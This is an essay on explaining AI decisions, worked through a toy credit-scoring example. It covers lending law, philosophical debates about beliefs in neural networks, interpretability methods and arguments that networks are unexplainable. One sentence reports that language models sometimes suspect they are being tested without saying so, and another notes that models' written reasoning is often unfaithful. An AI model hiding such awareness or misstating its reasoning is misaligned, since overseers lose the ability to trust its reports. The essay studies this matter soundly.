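The empty reason worked as well as the real one for the small favour, but no better than giving no reason for the large one. Each of the six groups had only 15 to 25 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The difference between the two favours suggests that people read reasons more carefully when more is at stake, so a refused borrower should be harder to fool than someone who gets an odd film recommendation.

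Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea in 2019 with a program that recommended food. They divided 30 people into groups that received no explanation, an empty one or a real one, and found signs that the empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. The study was small, and choosing a meal, like a request to make five photocopies, has lower stakes than a loan decision.

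Readers also prefer explanations with fewer causes. In experiments that Tania Lombrozo published in 2007, people diagnosed an alien with two symptoms. Either one disease caused both symptoms, or two diseases caused one each. People favoured the single disease, and chose the pair only when they had disproportionately strong evidence for it from how common the diseases were. The applicant's refusal depends on a combination of causes, so a letter that cites only her debt may seem better to her than the accurate one.

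Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to read language models' answers, with explanations, and judge how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the added length did not make the answers more accurate. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Their judgements improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to express doubt where the model's own probabilities were low. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which newer systems have replaced, but a better model would not necessarily correct the error, because it lay in how people read the explanations.

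If companies choose explanations by testing which ones users like, these tendencies could affect what the public hears. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) warns that varying explanations by audience conflicts with ethical principles that are the same for everyone. In its randomised study, selecting explanations by how readers responded tended to favour those less likely to expose an ethical problem. If an algorithm treats women unfairly, it does so regardless of who reads the explanation, but the most popular explanation may well be one that hides this.

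There is less evidence that tailoring explanations to personal characteristics helps. Robert Nimmo and colleagues (2024) studied 149 people who used a system that flagged inappropriate comments and explained its decisions. Of the many characteristics they measured, only age and the personality trait of openness affected how well people actually understood the system. They questioned whether explanations fitted to fine details of personality were worth pursuing. Their result is about readers' characteristics, and leaves open the more plausible idea that explanations should depend on what the reader is trying to do. For example, the applicant and the auditor need different letters even if they are the same age and equally open.

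Satisfaction is still worth measuring. A dissatisfied applicant may have found the letter unreadable, or it may have compared the decision with a different alternative from the one she had in mind, and the lender can find out which by asking her. But her satisfaction is not evidence that the letter is true, and it is only weak evidence that she understood it. Correctly predicting the result of a changed application would be better evidence of understanding. Someone who can examine the system has to check whether the explanation describes the right mechanism.

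### What American law requires a lender to say

A refused borrower usually cannot inspect the system, and the lender may prefer to say little. Lawmakers have therefore had to decide how well a lender's explanation must fit the borrower's needs and how truthful it must be. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires creditors to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit. According to the text reproduced by BankersOnline, citing the creditor's internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is insufficient, so a lender that told an applicant only "Your score was too low" would break the rule even if the statement were true.

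The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official comment on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a creditor gives to accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The creditor may not leave out a principal reason, and must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

The rule is less demanding about fit. It sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. A creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A notice that read "debt, time in job, missed payment" would probably satisfy the rule, but it would not tell the applicant how these factors combine or what she would gain by changing each one.

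The comments also cover lenders that combine a formula with human judgement. If an applicant's score falls into a grey band and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both the formula and the officer's judgement, so a letter that explained only her score would be incomplete. At the toy lender, this would apply to someone with a score of 0.

The CFPB had issued two further documents about AI. In 2022 it confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies fully to complex algorithms. In 2023 it addressed whether a creditor that used AI could rely on the checklist in the sample forms when the listed reasons were inaccurate or too general (CFPB, 2023). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

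Shanklin and colleagues report that the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official comments, and that a final rule of April 2026 kept the notice requirement while changing other parts of Regulation B. According to the copy of the regulation's Appendix C on CustomsMobile, which the site checked for updates in August 2026, ticking the closest reason on a form is still not enough if the creditor used a different factor. Nothing in the rule exempts algorithms, though lenders no longer have a plain statement that this requirement applies to AI.

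### Choosing the principal reasons

The comments allow several methods of choosing the reasons. One compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and another compares her with all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. This procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and reports the factors that counted most against her.

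The reference serves as the baseline, so the shares change with it. These are the refused applicant's shares for four references that the toy lender would approve:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income band | Missed payment | Debt | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income band 3, no missed payment, low debt, long time in job | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Income band 1, no missed payment, low debt, long time in job | 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
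| Income band 2, missed payment, low debt, long time in job | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Income band 2, missed payment, low debt, short time in job | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

With a very strong reference, all four factors tie, so a lender that wanted to give two reasons would have to pick them arbitrarily. Shanklin and colleagues sensibly recommend a reference close to the standard for approval, since the notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. But the last three references all score exactly 1 and still produce different notices. With the reference most like the applicant, the notice gives her debt as the only reason, and her new job gets no weight.

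An explanation can also omit the factors most worth correcting when those factors act in combination. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high use of her available credit. Together these raise her risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. A past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points of the joint effect to each factor, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either her credit history or her credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the record of her credit use were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

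Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this case but fail in others. If a lender imposes a penalty when either of two factors is bad, an applicant with both gains nothing by correcting only one, so the ranking gives neither factor any weight. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of method open but ask for a justification that refers to the notice's purposes, which include discouraging discrimination and helping applicants to correct errors or improve their applications. Helping applicants is a reason to name any factor whose correction would have changed the decision, and to tell them when two factors work together.

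### What European law requires

The leading European case began when an Austrian operator refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract to a customer known in court papers as CK. It refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy, but the information she received about her score suggested that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought she should get the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, Dun & Bradstreet would also have had to list other scores from the six months before and after hers.

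The General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to solely automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so that the person can understand the decision and contest it. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. A company must provide this explanation even if its system is complex.

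So the Court requires an explanation to be both true and suited to the person who asks, and it rejected the idea that complete disclosure can replace one. It suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the refused applicant, "With low debt, we would have approved you" is an explanation of this kind. A national court could still require more. The Court also expects the applicant to learn which of her data the lender used, and that sentence alone would tell her only about her debt.

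The Austrian court had asked whether the information must be broad enough for CK to verify that the decision rested on it, but the CJEU's answer contains no such requirement. Where a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. As with the separate letters to the applicant and the auditor, an official may receive details that the applicant does not. This protects the applicant only if the official checks that the simple version matches the detailed one.

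The right in CK's case concerns solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person or organisation bases on a system's output, if the system is in one of the Act's listed high-risk categories. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade body Leaseurope notes. An applicant refused credit by an officer who used her score could therefore ask how much it influenced him, as well as why he refused her.

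It is less clear when she can start to do so. The EU's *Article 86* was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 8 July 2026 the EU (2026) adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that delayed parts of the Act. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the regulation kept the general start date and delayed only certain obligations and categories of system. Article 86 was not among them, so it has formally applied since August.

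However, the final text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for the category that includes credit scoring. Someone who invokes Article 86 before then would have to argue that a system can be high-risk before the rules for classifying it apply. The text also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before that date unless their design later changes significantly, and it sets a separate deadline for public authorities. A private lender that keeps its present model could therefore argue that Article 86 does not cover it even after 2027. Its customers would then have to rely on the right that the CJEU recognised in CK's case, which covers them only if the decision was solely automated.

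## Explaining by reasons or by mechanism

A loan officer who turns down an applicant might tell her, "I thought you could lose your job, and I didn't want to make a loan that you couldn't repay." He explains his decision by something he believed and something he wanted, and she doesn't expect him to describe what happened in his brain. It is easy to write the same kind of explanation for a neural network, such as "The system refused her because it judged her job insecure and aims to avoid bad loans." Whether such an explanation can be faithful depends partly on what it takes to have a belief or a goal, and philosophers disagree about this.

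### Asking no more of machines than of people

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worried that people were holding automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimated how transparent human decision-makers can be. This is the double-standard charge. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, built on it to defend explanations in terms of beliefs and goals. His argument is roughly this:

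1. We usually accept a person's beliefs and goals as enough to judge whether her decision was justified, although they do not describe what happened in her brain.
2. A machine that takes over a person's role should meet the same standard as the person, unless there is a special reason for a different one.
3. Explanations by beliefs and goals work because they are short and let others predict what the decision-maker will do.
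4. Explanations of neural networks can have the same two features.
5. So such explanations are often enough to judge whether a machine's decision was justified, even if they do not describe its inner workings.

To support the first premise, Zerilli imagines a council that bans tall buildings. It could scan its members' brains before the vote, but residents would learn more from hearing that most members wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities. He defends the second premise partly by arguing that brains and neural networks are both too complex for anyone to follow step by step. A justifying explanation must name factors that really operated. He takes these to be the factors from which we could reliably predict the same outcome if events were replayed. The predictions should be clearly better than chance and at least as accurate as those that human officials' explanations allow.

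Zerilli's clearest example of the fourth premise is a network that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues trained in 2016 to tell wolves from huskies. They varied the pictures, watched the output, and found that the network relied on snow in the background. Zerilli rephrases this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone who knows that wolves can stand on grass can see that the classification was unjustified, without knowing anything about the network's weights.

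Zerilli accepts that some people need more than a system's reasons. An engineer who has to repair a malfunction needs to know the mechanism. Sometimes we know a system's reason but can't tell whether it is a good one. One medical system linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A doctor who knew only about the link could not have judged the system's advice.

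He also assumes that the systems he discusses, which learn from labelled examples, have no ulterior motives. That is reasonable for a program that sorts photographs but less safe for language models, since Anthropic has found signs that they sometimes suspect they are being tested but don't say so in what they write.

### The intentional stance

Zerilli does not claim that networks literally have beliefs. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we use our knowledge of what the parts are for, as when we consult a diagram of a chainsaw. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires.

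Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict its moves by tracing the electric currents or reading the code, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules. An opponent who ranks the perhaps 20 or 30 legal moves from wisest to most foolish can then expect it to choose one near the top. For a network that sorts applications, the goal is almost trivial: to give each one a score. Predicting its output therefore depends mostly on its beliefs, which include the information on the form and whatever general rules the network has learned.

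In 1991, Dennett argued that patterns of this kind are real. He compared them to a pattern in a picture made of dots, some of which are wrong. A description that gets a few dots wrong can still be much shorter than a list of every dot, but only if the dots contain a pattern. Likewise, a belief is real if attributing it to something lets us predict behaviour that we could otherwise predict only with far more information.

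On this view, an explanation by beliefs can be true of a network whatever its parts are doing, so it is a claim about behaviour, not mechanism. If "The system thinks that debt is riskier in a new job" is true of the lender that uses the formula, it must also be true of the lender that looks up the same results in a table.

### Whether the human case is different

Zerilli's second premise, that machines should meet the human standard by default, has met the most resistance. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people, but denies that this is good enough. Human brains evolved slowly and work in much the same way, so their hidden processes are fairly stable and familiar. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. Hill worries that they could discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect.

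When the loan officer cites the applicant's job, the applicant can be fairly sure, from what she knows about people, that the number of vowels in her surname had no effect. The same sentence about a network gives her no such assurance. This is a good reason to ask more of unfamiliar systems, but not of machines in general. Hill allows that the difference might disappear if there were a single, slowly changing kind of AI that we had long observed. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, similarly suggests that a solid record of good decisions would ease concerns about an algorithm. Such a record would support trust in the decisions, but it would not show that the explanations were true.

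People are also answerable for the reasons they give. Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that giving a reason partly commits a person to acting on it in future. If the officer explains a refusal by the applicant's short time in the job and then approves someone with an even newer one, others will criticise him for inconsistency. The commitment can affect later choices even when the stated reason was not the real reason for the earlier one. In follow-ups to experiments in which researchers secretly switched people's choices, participants tended to stick with the option they had been led to defend.

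A separate program that explains a network's decisions has no such effect on the network. If it names the wrong factor today, it will stay wrong until somebody corrects it. Peters had in mind systems in which one program decides and another explains. The contrast with people is weaker for a language model that reasons in writing before it decides, because its stated reasons can influence the decision, though usually only within that conversation. Even for a person, keeping to a reason afterwards makes her more predictable but does not make her original explanation faithful.

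Some lawyers see accountability as a reason to keep the human standard. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, argues that if a public agency must explain AI-supported decisions as it explains any others, it remains fully responsible for them and people can question it in ordinary language. This protects an applicant only if someone at the agency can find out whether its answers are true.

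### Cheap reasons

*Justifiability and AI* records a common criticism that programs explaining a network's decisions afterwards merely rationalise them. Rationalising is very easy when an explanation cites beliefs and goals. For example, "The system judged you too risky and wants to avoid losses" fits any lender's refusal. But Zerilli's standard excludes this explanation, because nobody could use it to predict who will be refused.

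Testing whether an explanation helps people predict a system's results does not exclude all false explanations. In an example from Peters, a system predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and age, ethnicity and criminal history are correlated in the records. The system relies on ethnicity, but the explaining program gives age as the reason. An observer who believed the explanation would still predict many results correctly. Zerilli considers a similar case, in which the explanation cites race although the system uses only age and criminal history. He calls the explanation somewhat misleading, but still valuable if it predicts the scores accurately.

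Predicting the results of applications as they arrive seems too weak a test of whether a reason operated. The explanation "The system distrusts people from your area" could predict the toy lender's decisions better than chance if poorer areas have more refusals, but an applicant who moved house because of it would gain nothing.

### Seventeen propositions in one network

Dennett's view allows a belief to be real even if no part of the system stores it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that our ordinary idea of belief requires more. Their example is Inspector Clouseau, who hears a butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed and the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief, or both, could have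 led him to this conclusion. We assume there is a fact about which did, so we treat beliefs as separate states that have meanings and can each be active or idle on a given occasion. Ramsey and colleagues call this assumption propositional modularity.

They then built a network that seems to violate it. The network had 16 input units, four units in a middle layer and one output unit. They trained it on 16 propositions, ten true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false, such as "Fish have fleas". They encoded each proposition as a string of 16 ones and zeros, half for the animal and half for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified some propositions outside the training set, such as "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales"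 as false.

A fully connected network of this size has 73 weights and constants. Many of them contribute to every answer, and each helps to encode many propositions, so no single one stores the belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues trained another network in the same way with a seventeenth proposition added, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many of their weights and constants, and no particular difference corresponded to the new fact, whereas a database would have stored it as one more record.

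The argument has two premises:

- **Separateness:** a belief, in the ordinary sense, is a separate state with a meaning, which can help to cause one output and play no part in another.
- **Absence:** networks of this kind contain no such states.

It follows that nothing in the network is a belief in the ordinary sense, and that it makes no sense to ask which belief caused an output. Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory works like this, then beliefs do not exist, any more than phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. They left open whether it does. For an AI system, there is no such uncertainty, because the network is the thing to be explained.

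The comparison of the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks. Networks that start training from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn the same facts, so widespread differences are little evidence of where the extra fact is stored. The argument has to rest on the claim that the weights for different propositions cannot be separated.

### Which premise the replies deny

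One reply identifies a belief with the pattern of activation that its proposition produces. For "Dogs have fur", the four middle units had values of 21, 75, 73 and 12, and other propositions produced other values. Each pattern is a distinct state, so on this view the network does have distinct beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last, since someone can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas a network has only one pattern of activation at a time.

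Another reply is that the belief is a disposition, a standing tendency to produce that pattern when the proposition comes up. Dispositions do last, as a sugar lump is soluble even when dry. But the same weights underlie all of the network's dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues see no way for one to be active while another is idle. The reply therefore doesn't show that the network has beliefs that can act separately. It better supports the possibility that believing something just is being disposed to respond in certain ways, and that we were wrong to expect a separate inner cause. Dennett's patterns lead to the same conclusion. "Which belief caused it?" may then have no answer beyond what the system would have done in other circumstances.

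The strongest challenge to absence is that states can be separate without being in separate places, as the loan network shows. One of its three middle units carries the combination of debt and a new job, another carries the income band, and the third carries the missed payment. Suppose an engineer adds a layer of three units after them. The first new unit adds the combination to the income band, the second adds the combination to the missed payment, and the third adds all three. The refused applicant's activations in the new layer are (3, 2, 4). With output weights of −1, −3 and 2, her score is still −3 − 6 + 8 = −1, and everyone else's score also stays the same.

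No unit in the new layer represents only the combination. If the engineer sets the middle unit to 0, the score jumps to 5, which no real application could receive. But adding the first two activations and subtracting the last always recovers the combination, here 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. If she subtracts 1 from all three activations, she removes the combination and leaves the income band and the missed payment unchanged. The activations become (2, 1, 3), and the score rises to −2 − 3 + 6 = 1, which means approval. Researchers call a pattern of change across units like this a direction.

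Researchers have found such directions in trained networks. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Li's team used probes, small classifiers that read a single fact from the activations, such as whether there was a black tile on square e4. When they altered the activations so that the probe read white instead of black, the network made moves that suited a board with a white tile on that square.

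Ramsey and colleagues conceded in 1990 that discovering a hidden, separable coding would seriously undermine their argument. The Othello result is such a discovery, but only for what a network represents while it processes one input. Lasting beliefs would have to be in the weights, and the evidence for those is less clear. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its advice to people who wanted to see the tower also changed to flying to Rome, as if it had acquired a new belief. But Chalmers reports that later tests found such edits often work in only one direction, so that a prompt about a tower in Rome did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". The edit therefore changed more than one memorised sentence, but less than would change if a person came to believe the tower was in Rome.

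### Logging what a system thinks

Chalmers wants to turn such findings into a research programme called propositional interpretability, which explains a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of propositional attitudes. These are relations to a proposition, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be, or thinking it probable. Finding the concepts that are active in a network is not enough, because the same concepts occur in "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". Finding the proposition is not enough either, because a system might believe that lenders often refuse members of a certain group, or it might have this as a goal.

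Chalmers avoids arguments about whether machines have minds by allowing for generalised attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat has them in a minimal sense, since it represents the present temperature and aims at another. This also loosens the separateness premise, because he thinks a network can have attitudes even if its design contains no distinct parts for beliefs and desires.

The long-term aim is a thought logger, a system that reads another system's computation and lists its most relevant attitudes over time. In Chalmers's chess example, the log records, in order, the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. An applicant would need what he calls reason logging, which also links two attitudes when one played a substantial role in forming the other. An engineer would also want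 mechanism logging, which shows which parts of the system were responsible.

No existing method comes close to this. Chalmers finds a different obstacle in each:

| Method | What it can log | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which damages activations and restores them piece by piece to find where a fact matters | A fact that the researcher names in advance | It handles one fact at a time, and the results depend heavily on wording |
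| Probes | Whether a proposition named in advance is true, according to the network | Researchers must already know the truth in the training examples |
| Sparse autoencoders | An open-ended list of active features | Most features look like concepts, not whole propositions |
| Chain of thought | Full sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities | The text is often unfaithful and leaves things out |

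Combining concepts into propositions is a separate problem. A network given text about Greg in Italy and someone else in France must represent who lives where. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues recovered propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" by using one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to detect which name belonged with which country. The method is promising but works only for types of fact chosen in advance.

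Goals are even harder to identify than beliefs. A researcher can train a probe for a belief about an Othello board because she can look at the board, but she has no independent record of a network's goals. There is also no agreed theory of what determines the meaning of an internal state. Chalmers describes two leading ideas, that a state represents what it carries information about, and that it represents whatever the system uses it to deal with. He notes that philosophers increasingly appeal to both. An explanation of a decision must take use into account, because a network may carry information about the postcode that has no effect on the refusal.

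### What a reason must predict

An explanation by beliefs and goals can be more than a rationalisation if it implies what will happen when somebody changes something, and if those predictions could turn out wrong. Suppose a language model refuses the applicant, and the lender writes, "The system took your job to be insecure, and it was trying to avoid loans that people might not repay." Before running any tests, an auditor can write down what this implies:

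| Change | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Her file now includes proof of a permanent contract | Refusal becomes less likely |
| Her file gives another postcode | No change |
| The model's instructions say that a public fund will cover any losses | Refusal becomes less likely, although the model still takes her job to be insecure |
| Researchers weaken the direction for "insecure job" in the activations and leave her file alone | Refusal becomes less likely |
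| Researchers strengthen that direction for someone with a secure job | Refusal becomes more likely |

Changing the instructions tests how the model's belief and goal combine, which a list of important factors would miss. Beliefs and goals work together, so the same belief should lead to a different decision when the goal no longer counts against the loan. Chalmers regards some version of this principle as part of what believing and desiring are. If the model refused her just as often with the public fund in place, the lender would have reason to doubt that the stated goal influenced the refusal.

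A large enough disturbance anywhere in a network can change its output, so researchers who test activations should also push them equally far in unrelated directions and check that the decision changes less. They should check that the label is accurate too. Chalmers mentions a feature in one of Anthropic's models that seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge but also responded to other bridges. A direction labelled "insecure job" might likewise stand for youth, and then the lender's sentence would be false even though every change to the activations had the predicted effect.

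Changing the file and the instructions tests only how the system behaves. For Dennett, reliably behaving this way is enough for a system to have the belief. But most applicants would probably understand "took your job to be insecure" to mean that something in the system represented their insecure job and led to the refusal. A lender that has not tested the activations should therefore claim only that the system is less likely to refuse people who can prove that their jobs are permanent.

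## The argument that distributed computation cannot be put into words

A short phrase can describe what each unit represents in the three-unit loan network. This is seldom true of units in large trained networks, where a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Some researchers conclude that certain decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and understandable.

### Three features in two units

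The rearranged loan layer, whose activations for the refused applicant are (3, 2, 4), is a distributed representation because each item is spread over several units and each unit carries several items. That layer has as many units as items, so simple arithmetic recovers each item exactly. By contrast, a network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a missed payment, and a layer has one dimension for each unit.

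Suppose an engineer wants to store three features from the loan form in a layer of only two units, which can take negative values. She gives each feature a direction, a pair of numbers that she adds to the activations when the feature is present:

missed payment: (1, 0)

high debt: (−0.5, 0.87)

short time in job: (−0.5, −0.87)

On a graph, these are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, she multiplies the activations by that feature's pair of numbers and adds the products. An applicant with only a missed payment produces activations of (1, 0), so the reading for a missed payment is 1. But the reading for high debt is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, although his debt is low. This false reading, called interference, arises because only two directions on a flat surface can be at right angles to each other, so a third has to overlap with them.

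The network can remove this interference by replacing negative readings with zeros:

| Features present | Activations | Readings (missed payment, debt, job) | After replacing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Missed payment | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Missed payment, high debt | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

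With one feature present, the readings are perfect. With two, they fall to half their proper size. With all three, the directions cancel out, and the network cannot distinguish an applicant who has all three features from one who has none. The refused applicant has all three, so this layer would be useless to the lender. Superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once.

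*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the general formulas:

x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Here f is the list of features, the columns of W are their directions, and x is the list of activations. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants, all 0 in the example. Multiplying Wᵀ by W gives a grid that shows how much each feature changes the value read for every other feature.

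In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small networks learned such arrangements in training. When features were often present together, a network with two dimensions stored only the two most important of five. When features were present rarely enough, it stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is present gives each neighbour a false reading of about 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading removes this error but also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this shrinking as a general consequence of suppressing interference.

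Superposition does not by itself prevent an explanation in words. All three loan features have names, and someone who knows their directions can read them well enough when few are present. But no list of what each unit stands for could be right, and a sentence such as "The network registered high debt" may be based on a noisy reading.

### The argument

A case against explanation in words therefore needs more than superposition. The strongest one combines claims that different researchers have made:

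1. Any account of a large network that is short enough for a person to follow will be wrong on some inputs.
2. Such networks use concepts for which we have no words.
3. Several incompatible accounts of the mechanism fit the same network equally well.
4. So nobody can truthfully explain the network's decisions in words.

Each premise would have to be refuted separately, because each threatens a different criterion. The network's size limits how complete an explanation can be, missing vocabulary makes it hard to fit the explanation to its reader, and rival mechanisms cast doubt on its faithfulness.

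### Whether a short account must be wrong

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a mortgage system that considers a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred and the network's weights would not be very useful. One that listed only the top two would be easy to follow, but he considers it inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

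He supports this with a counting argument about compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter string. He argues that, likewise, some decisions cannot have an explanation that is shorter than the full model and keeps everything relevant. The counting argument shows that some strings cannot be shortened, but it does not show that trained networks are among them. The second lender's table, for example, has 32 rows, and the first lender's formula reproduces all of them in one line.

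Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, has a result about each particular model. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao treats an explanation as a function g that approximates the model f, and proves that:

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

The constant c depends only on the programming language. The proof is that if g matched the model on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so the shortest program for f could not be longer than the one for g.

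The theorem is sound, but it doesn't establish how long an explanation has to be. No general method can calculate K(f), and the number of weights doesn't determine it, since a billion weights could implement a one-line formula. For a language model that can answer questions about thousands of towns, K(f) must be far greater than the length of any letter. The theorem also guarantees only that there will be at least one error, which could be on an input that nobody will ever enter. There could also be many errors, as with the simplified loan formula, which gives the wrong decision for 8 of the 32 combinations.

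Rao also calculates how the length of an explanation can grow with the number of inputs. Anyone can approximate a smooth function by dividing each input's range into steps and listing one output for each cell of the resulting grid. With Yampolskiy's hundred facts and ten steps for each, the grid would have 10¹⁰⁰ cells. Such a list is not always necessary, because a scoring formula that added up a hundred facts would need only about a hundred terms.

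A more basic objection is that the applicant did not ask for a function that reproduces the lender's. "With low debt, we would have approved you" gives the result for one altered application. Rao's theorem does not apply to this sentence because it does not approximate the whole formula. Rao also shows that an explanation required to match the model only near one input can always be at least as accurate as a global one of the same length. If only the applicant's debt may vary, the formula has only two results, and one sentence can give both. The 98 other facts in Yampolskiy's example do not make such a sentence inaccurate, because it leaves them at their actual values and does not claim that they had no effect.

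Rao concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret and negligible error together, and suggests that some proposals require something mathematically impossible. This criticism would be fair if a law required a short rule that matched a model on every input, but the CJEU's ruling in CK's case does not. An explanation of how far a change in a customer's data would have changed the result can be exactly right for a model of any size.

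A single decision can still have too many causes to explain in words. Suppose a lender checks 100 items and refuses anyone with 50 or more marks against them. An applicant with 60 marks would have to remove 11 to avoid refusal, so removing any one mark would not have changed the decision. Because all the marks count equally, the lender can still give a short, true explanation: "You had 60 marks against you, and we refuse at 50." But if the weight of each mark depended on many of the others, there might be no accurate summary shorter than the full list. Knowing the size of the network is not enough to tell whether a decision is like this, because that depends on how its causes combine.

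### Concepts without names

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. One of its examples is the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised observers, AlphaGo went on to win, and people have yet to work out the general concept behind the move.

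A familiar word can also hide a difference between its usual meaning and what part of a model responds to. OpenAI researchers found that the activation of a single unit in a language model tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and the unit became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably doesn't respond to exactly what we mean by sentiment.

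Despite their title, they concede that it may be possible to describe any machine concept in words, though the description could be long and cumbersome, as if we had to describe a house each time because we had no word for one. They propose coining new words and teaching them. They cite work from 2023 in which Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title. This is good evidence that people can learn some machine concepts, but weaker evidence that anyone can put them into words, because people can learn a concept from examples without being able to define it.

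Hewitt and colleagues tried out the idea by adding new words to Gemma, a language model from Google. For each word, they adjusted only the list of numbers that represents it and left the rest of the model unchanged. They trained it on pairs of responses to prompts that contained the word, with one response in each pair marked as better.

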